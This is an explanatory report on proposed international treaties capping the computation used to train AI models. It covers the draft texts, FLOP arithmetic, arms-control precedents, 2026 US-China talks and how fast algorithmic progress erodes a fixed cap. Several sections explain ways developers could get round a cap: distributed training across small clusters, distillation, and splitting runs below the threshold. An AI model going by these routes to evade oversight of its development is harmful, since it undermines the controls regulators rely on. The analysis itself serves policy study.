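# International limits on AI training: how they would fit existing treaties and arms-control precedent

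## What a training cap is and where the proposals stand

A training cap is a legal ban on training AI models with more than a stated amount of computation. Supporters want states to adopt a cap by international agreement, so that no country or company could exceed it while others held back. Several groups have published draft agreements since 2023. As of early December 2026, no state has signed one, and no treaty limits the computation used to train a model.

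An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts those numbers. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words.

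Every shift comes down to additions and multiplications. Engineers call these steps floating-point operations, or FLOP, and use the total as the size of the run. For ordinary language models they have a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × (numbers in the model) × (tokens of training text)

Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Two of these operations go into guessing the next token and four into working out the corrections. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, or FLOP. NVIDIA's H100 chip, a common unit for counting AI computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in real use. A thousand H100s would need about two and a half weeks to train this model.

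### Why drafters limit computation

The drafters worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Banning those abilities directly would come too late, because nobody can tell what a model can do from its design, and by the time testers find a dangerous ability, the model exists and people can copy it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a limit must apply before training. Developers do know roughly how many FLOP a training run will take before they start it.

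Large runs also leave physical traces, because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the treaty proposals, repeats a common description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find and count the chips and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Models trained with more computation have also performed better on average, regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both used FLOP counts to trigger extra duties for developers, but not to forbid any training.

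The main complaint against the method is that scaling laws are observed regularities, not laws of nature. Some researchers want a threshold that combines several measures, but Scholefield and colleagues report that the candidate measures all have problems. A model's architecture is hard to quantify, and no standard measure of data quality exists. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes expected capabilities in its proposed threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict. Drafters therefore seem to stay with computation more because two governments that distrust each other could both check it than because it measures danger well. That is a respectable reason, but it means a state could comply fully with the cap and still end up with a dangerous model trained below it.

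### Three drafts

The oldest of the main texts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote it with Akash Wasil and took some of its principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Parties would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Between that threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold", developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause also limits capability by banning human-level AI and superintelligence at any FLOP count. The draft defines these terms but includes no test for deciding when a system meets the definitions.

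Much of the rest of Miotti's text commits the parties to negotiate. They would report their own large concentrations of chips, but would work out the inspection rules and set up the agency to run inspections through later good-faith talks. That agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. One article, which has no counterpart in most arms treaties, would require each state to write and rehearse an emergency plan for halting a training run in progress.

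Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, propose a softer, "conditional" treaty that would let developers exceed its threshold under strict audit. Auditors would examine the model, the security around it and the company's governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several states have set up to study and test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks looked unacceptable.

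A conditional treaty therefore depends on how good the audits are, and the same review describes their limits. Small changes in how testers word a question can shift a model's results considerably. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model can also pass a test of biological knowledge and still be no help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti, an analyst discussed in the review, wants tests realistic enough that a bad result would persuade any policymaker to step in. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal, because with today's tests many audits would be inconclusive. An inconclusive audit would let a training run go ahead if auditors had to show that it was dangerous, but would stop it if developers had to show that it was safe, in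 which case the treaty would work much like a cap.

The most elaborate proposal, published in November 2025, is from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. The United States and China would lead a coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, and other states would join over time. The coalition would prohibit training runs above, again, 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal starts with these two countries because of how soon rivals could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might take six months to catch up if only the United States paused, and that rivals elsewhere might take perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcement beyond their borders.

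To verify compliance with the threshold, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move them into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which training is banned, but only about 18 days to reach 10²², where approval and monitoring begin. The chip limit therefore makes the ban quite hard to evade, but the lower threshold would be much easier to evade.

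The proposal's most contentious part is its limit on research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a given result would take about one-eightieth of the original FLOP, and a fixed cap would have lost most of its effect. They also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary improvement. They would therefore forbid research that advances general AI or undermines the agreement's checks, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence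 gathering.

The two drafts with an outright ban treat existing models differently. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Miotti's text would make it unlawful to possess or use. The MIRI proposal forbids new training but lets people keep using existing models. That makes it far easier to persuade governments to accept, but it works only if no existing model is too dangerous to run. Its drafters concede that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. They judged their plan technically sufficient for the AI of late 2025 but warned that delay could make it inadequate.

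### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A draft by a private group has no legal force. Governments would have to negotiate and adopt their own text, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for the steps after adoption. States usually sign first. If a treaty also requires ratification, as Miotti's would, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's duties, but the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. A signatory that used this period for a final, very large training run would invite the accusation that it had done so.

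Ratification is the act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as binding, normally after approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent, and in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. A ratified treaty still takes effect only when it meets its own condition for entry into force, commonly a set number of ratifications, and drafters can choose that condition badly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify. The United States and China both signed but never ratified, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

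A state that completes these steps becomes a party. A non-party has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents, so drafters worry about the countries that stay out. Companies are not parties. If a laboratory in California carried out a forbidden training run, the United States would be responsible to the other parties, while the laboratory would be liable only under American law. A training cap therefore needs legislation in each country, with licences, reporting rules and penalties. A government that failed to pass it could not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaching the treaty.

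Governments often prefer a political commitment, a written promise that is not legally binding. It needs no ratification, so leaders can announce it the day they agree to it. A state that breaks one may still lose trust or face retaliation. A later government can let the commitment lapse without any formal step.

Most comparisons for a training cap come from arms control. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear activity to detect any diversion of material to weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and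 has an inspectorate.

### Who wants a cap and who does not

The case for a cap comes mainly from people who expect superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at every mental task, to escape human control. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and they argue that no other industry is allowed to take risks anywhere near that large. They think AI developers face a collective action problem. Each developer believes the others will continue regardless, so stopping alone achieves little, and only an agreement that covers everyone would change their incentives.

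Support for stopping superintelligence is much wider than support for any one draft. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public backing. Signing it did not mean endorsing a specific FLOP limit. Miotti records that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI, have both publicly supported international cooperation against the danger, but this also falls short of endorsing a cap.

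The most powerful opponent is the US government, whose objections are about innovation and leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump warned at the Shenzhen summit in November that regulation could hold innovation back. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. On that view, a cap would give up the lead that keeps the country safe. The MIRI drafters list the loss of that lead among their plan's drawbacks, along with forgone benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets.

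Others share the worry about AI but prefer domestic licensing, early access for those who defend computer networks, a joint international project, or a race to stay ahead while slowing rivals. For that last strategy, Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent.

Another objection concerns civil liberties, because a state that tracks chips, watches training runs and keeps files on researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their reply is strong if one thinks superintelligence is close, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

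### Diplomacy in 2026

None of the year's agreements comes close to setting a training cap. The most important talks were between the United States and China, which the MIRI proposal would put in charge. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next round as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. In July, 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China, according to Asia Times.

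The September dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, a contrast Roytburg drew at the time in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On the day of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the summit.

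At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for their governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers that term to artificial intelligence). The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Each government published its own account of the summit, and the Chinese one was a single page with little detail, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Judging by these accounts, the agreement is a political commitment.

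On November 10, Bessent went a little further, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the value of at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent also described a more specific agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how that would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

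This is a small beginning compared with the drafts, but it is relevant to them. One of the fourteen articles in Miotti's treaty includes an international hotline. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they lay out a staged route to it that starts with confidence-building and transparency. The incident channel would fit among those first steps.

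Chip policy is moving the other way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The MIRI plan also relies on export controls, but chiefly against states outside the coalition, whereas Washington is applying them to China, the coalition's intended co-leader. AsiaOne reports that Bessent also said China was ordering few of the American chips it may still buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. Each new chipmaker makes it harder to run a tracking scheme that depends on there being few of them.

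Other governments have acted in smaller groups. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

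UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal. On November 23 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera (November 2026), in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He had already backed an international AI body similar to the IAEA in 2023. Trump and Xi are scheduled to meet again before that deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

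## Writing the limit as a number

A numerical limit needs a unit, a way of counting and a figure. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring from 10²² FLOP, and cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Each government would also have to register every cluster of chips above the 16-H100 limit and update the register at least every 90 days.

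The 10²³ limit is there because the ban would come too late to stop developers from training some large models. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from changing them much.

### How the thresholds fit together

One sum links the limits on training to the limit on hardware:

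time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

The H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second is for 16-bit arithmetic. It can do about twice as many in 8-bit, which stores each number in half the space. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Each chip then manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 chips manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Dividing 10²² by that gives roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. (The 18 days and five years mentioned earlier assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak, which takes two and a half times as long.)

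| Threshold | What applies above it | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training run | 2 years |

Even on these faster assumptions, small clusters hardly threaten the outright ban, but someone with a lawful, unregistered cluster could break the limit on further training in 73 days.

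A lower hardware limit would help, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. Scher and colleagues think finding a site with 100,000 chips is easy, and finding one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 partly because very few individuals own that many chips, and they accept that it might have to drop to eight. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

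Developers under a cap would want to keep their count low, so the counting rules matter as much as the figures. Under the MIRI rules, a developer counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit operations doesn't lower the count. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work together over a network. The newer text also limits a cluster's memory, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters.

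The definitions still leave a gap, because the thresholds apply to each run and no rule adds up successive runs on the same model. A developer could propose five rounds of further training, each just under 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse, because any run above 10²² FLOP needs their approval, but a finished treaty should not leave the decision to their discretion.

### Europe's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in MIRI's ban, but developers may lawfully train models above it. The Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

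The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still gives the figure as 10²⁵, although legislators amended other parts of the Act this year. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

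The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. This is a discouraging sign for a treaty, because the Commission has not changed the number even though it can do so without a rival power's agreement.

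The two thresholds could also move in opposite directions over time. The Commission has to keep its figure in line with the state of the art, so it might reasonably raise the figure as ordinary models grow. A training cap is meant to keep models below a fixed level of danger, so the parties would have to lower it as algorithms improve.

### Tons of battleship

A numerical limit in an arms treaty has to use a quantity that the parties can measure and that tracks the danger for as long as the treaty lasts. Arms control has a century of experience with numerical limits.

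In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to halt an expensive race in battleships. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage, at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. To meet those totals, the powers scrapped dozens of ships, which the treaty listed by name. The US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, about three-quarters complete, as a target. Japan refused to give up its new *Mutsu*, so the others let Japan keep it and took extra ships of their own in exchange.

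The negotiators first had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. They used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The extra fuel that navies needed to cross oceans therefore didn't count against their limits. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments sent each other the tonnage and dimensions of new ships, and foreign naval experts judged whether the figures were plausible. This was enough to rule out a secret, vastly oversized ship, but not smaller violations. Italy built cruisers well over their declared weight, and the British got good evidence of it only in 1936, when one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, put into Gibraltar for repairs.

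The battleship limits held for more than a decade, but the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, and all five navies were soon building cruisers to those limits. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on cruiser totals in London in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later Japan was building the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and nearly twice the old maximum tonnage. By that time aircraft carriers were overtaking battleships in importance, so battleship tonnage was a poorer measure of naval power than it had been in 1922.

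A training cap would probably shift effort similarly, toward methods of improving AI that use little training. Other states would also have much less time to react. A shipyard took about three years to build a battleship, whereas on the MIRI assumptions a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days.

### 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. They promised to end underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from March 1976. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent because it hindered work on the largest warheads, much as a training cap would hinder work on the largest models. The treaty took sixteen years to enter into force, largely because the two governments could not agree on how to measure the yield of each other's tests from abroad.

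Each side estimated the other's tests from seismic waves. A tenfold increase in yield adds only about 0.75 to the seismic magnitude, so a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada also absorbs more of the waves than the older, harder rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion registered roughly a third of a magnitude unit higher than an American one of the same yield. An analyst who ignored this difference would overstate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.33/0.75), or nearly three, and mistake a lawful 150-kiloton test for one of more than 400 kilotons.

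The 1974 protocol provided for an exchange of data to calibrate these estimates, but only after ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent. President Carter preferred a complete test ban. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Both governments said throughout that they were respecting the limit.

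The two sides settled the matter by measuring at close range. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to a test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. After this Joint Verification Experiment, the two sides agreed on a new protocol that allowed such measurements at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

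Developers can predict the size of a training run fairly well, and under the MIRI draft they would give inspectors the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP in advance. Outsiders have much less information. At best, a foreign intelligence agency could count the chips and measure their power use, then guess how efficiently they ran and at what precision. The two sets of assumptions used above for 16 H100s give estimates that differ by a factor of two and a half, about the size of the error that complicated the test ban. Before ratifying an agreement, the United States and China could run their own joint experiment, with each side measuring a run of known size in the other's data centre.

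The test-ban negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody can predict a test's yield exactly. A training cap would need a similar allowance for runs that overshoot their estimates.

### Iran's three caps

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal started from a length of time. They wanted Iran to need at least a year, up from two or three months, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This breakout time depends on how enriched the country's uranium already is, how much of it there is, and how many centrifuges can enrich it further. The deal capped all three:

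- Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent uranium-235, enough for a power reactor. Weapons generally use about 90 percent.
- It could keep 300 kilograms of that material, down from about 10,000.
- It could enrich with 5,060 centrifuges, out of roughly 19,000 that it had installed.

The low percentage mattered because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

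These numbers were more reliable than tons or kilotons because inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, and the physics connecting it to a bomb does not change. Only the centrifuge count could become outdated, since one advanced machine can replace several old ones. The negotiators therefore also restricted Iran's research on advanced centrifuges, a close precedent for the research limits in the MIRI draft.

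The deal collapsed despite its good numerical limits. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran began to exceed the caps in July 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied. By then Iranian engineers had learned to run much better centrifuges, and no later agreement could undo that knowledge.

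The MIRI draft also links its limits through time, but it has no equivalent of the amount of uranium in a bomb, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. It uses 10²⁴ FLOP because models trained with that much computation seemed safe with the algorithms of 2025, and because a low figure leaves some room for error.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms and data reduce that margin over time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years achieve what took 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at the start, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the European threshold. To hold capability steady, the parties would by then have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and the limit on unregistered hardware from 16 H100s to less than one.

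The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of about 1.8 to 6.3.

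Most newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the older figure, his estimate is meant to include post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or reasoner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about tenfold, from individual results between twofold and 400-fold, and warns that the method is quite unreliable.

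MIRI produced the highest of these central figures a month after publishing its draft treaty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models from 2023 to 2025 and picks out those at each level of capability that used less computation than any before them. The slope of a line through each level's record-holders gives a yearly rate. The median slope was 16-fold and a weighted average was about 60-fold. A few unusual models can greatly change these slopes, and Ho mentions cases where the same approach gave 30,000-fold.

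The last two columns below show how each rate would affect the draft. The hundredfold margin is the gap between 10²⁴ FLOP and 10²⁶ FLOP, the point at which training with the starting year's methods would become dangerous. The 10²⁶ figure is only an illustration.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Gain at a fixed cap after three years | Time to use up a hundredfold margin | Time until one H100 does the work of 16 |
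|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 11 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 27 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1,000 | 2 years | 14 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 4,100 | 20 months | 1 year |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 216,000 | 13 months | 8 months |

The lowest estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which argues that much of the measured improvement came from a few inventions that help large runs far more than small ones. In its experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, part of the yearly gain came from training runs getting larger, and that part would disappear once a treaty stopped their growth.

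This is the best reason to hope that a cap would hold longer than the table suggests, but it is too weak to base plans on. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the yearly figure depends on extending their trends five orders of magnitude further. Better training data probably also accounts for much of the progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap. A cap would also force researchers who now get their results from scale to seek them in small runs, and some would succeed. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the most helpful evidence would be measurements of efficiency at several scales.

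A cap on training computation would slow AI progress even if efficiency tripled every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold gains in efficiency, that makes effective computation grow 15-fold a year. A cap that everyone obeyed, with no limits on research, would reduce this growth to threefold, which is about two-fifths of the former pace on the logarithmic scale usually used for AI progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, progress under the cap would be about three-fifths as fast as without it.

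### What FLOP leave out

Two developers who use the same number of FLOP can produce models with very different capabilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computation needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP by the most efficient developer could therefore match a run of 6 × 10²⁵ by the least efficient. Limits on uranium have no comparable problem. An equal cap on FLOP would also favour whichever country had the better methods, and the other country would be aware of this.

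Some training methods further weaken the link between training computation and ability. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and inherits much of its ability. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training computation. Synthetic data works similarly, since an existing model writes or cleans the text that a new one learns from. The models that people could keep under the MIRI agreement, many of them trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, would be very well suited to both methods.

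The computation a teacher model uses to write training text for another model is easy to overlook. The EU AI Act's recitals count synthetic data generation toward a model's total. The MIRI draft counts computation that adjusts a model's weights, so it would seem to leave out the teacher's work. However, it would restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list, which also covers ways of producing data. Inspectors could bar distillation in those runs, but nobody would check smaller ones.

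Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each question, as reasoning models do, which takes more computation but no further training. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that ten times as much computation in use can substitute for ten to a hundred times as much in training. A laboratory could therefore stay under the cap and, by using much more computation to run its model, match the performance of a model trained above the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that their draft would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon.

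Distributed training, in which distant clusters train one model together, could be used to get around the hardware limit instead. Twenty-four clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if sending data between them took no time. In practice, these transfers slow training considerably, though less as methods improve. The MIRI definition already treats such a network as a single cluster, so using one this way would be illegal, but inspectors would have to find it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests tightening memory limits, permitting only smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that skilled operators might hide it.

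### Low thresholds and limits on research

The draft agreement first addresses these problems by setting a low limit. It bans training at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. Monitoring from 10²² FLOP upward would also show inspectors whether permitted models kept getting better at the same size. If they did, the parties could lower the limits under the agreement's wider procedures for change.

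Low limits catch medical, scientific and industrial projects that worry nobody, so the MIRI draft lets its technical body grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology. Every exception gives someone a reason to describe a general model as a specialised one. Lower limits also cover smaller owners of computing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the computation available per dollar multiplies by about 1.3 each year, on top of the gains in algorithms. On the threefold estimate of those gains, the money needed for a given capability falls almost fourfold a year. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and they do not want governments to monitor those computers.

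Their limits on research are meant to prevent the drift by stopping the work that causes it. The limits would cover research on better training methods for general AI, distributed training, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making those chips. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish work that the agreement's technical body classed as prohibited. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks some limits of this kind would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Given the estimates above, "a few months" seems too pessimistic for a cap with a hundredfold margin, but a cap is unlikely to last a decade without limits on research.

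The research ban would have major drawbacks. Society would give up cheaper chips that use less power, along with general methods that would also have improved medical or scientific models. Officials would have to decide which ideas count as general, which would be hard because a better way to train a model of proteins may well be a better way to train a chatbot. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea but defend this one as necessary.

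American nuclear law is one possible precedent. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works privately. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Cryptography is a less encouraging example. The United States controlled strong encryption as a munition until 1996, but by then the software had already spread around the world. AI research looks more like cryptography, because its results are ideas and code that can be copied in seconds, and thousands of people already know the field.

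Scher and colleagues also assumed that humans do the research, judging in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later Barnett described companies racing to automate AI research and warned that limits aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if the companies succeeded. The stability of the FLOP cap thus depends on limits on research, which contain no number. Inspectors enforcing those limits would have to judge what a piece of research is for, which is also the difficulty with the ban on biological weapons.

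## A new agreement: treaty, framework convention or political commitment

Governments that had settled on a cap would still have to choose what kind of agreement to put it in. A treaty binds the successors of the leaders who sign it, but it takes time to negotiate and ratify, and a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. The time needed has varied greatly among past agreements.

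| Agreement | Form | Talks | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Bilateral treaty | 2½ years | 4 months |
| New START, 2010 | Bilateral treaty | About 1 year | 10 months |
| NPT, 1968 | Open treaty | About 3 years | 20 months |
| CWC, 1993 | Open treaty | About 12 years | 4 years 3 months |
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | Open treaty | 2 years 8 months | Not in force |
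| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Open treaty, through the UN General Assembly | Under 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Ozone convention, 1985 | Framework convention | About 3 years | 3½ years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Protocol | 9 months | 15 months |
| US and Soviet nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Political commitment | 8 days | None needed |

### A treaty between Washington and Beijing

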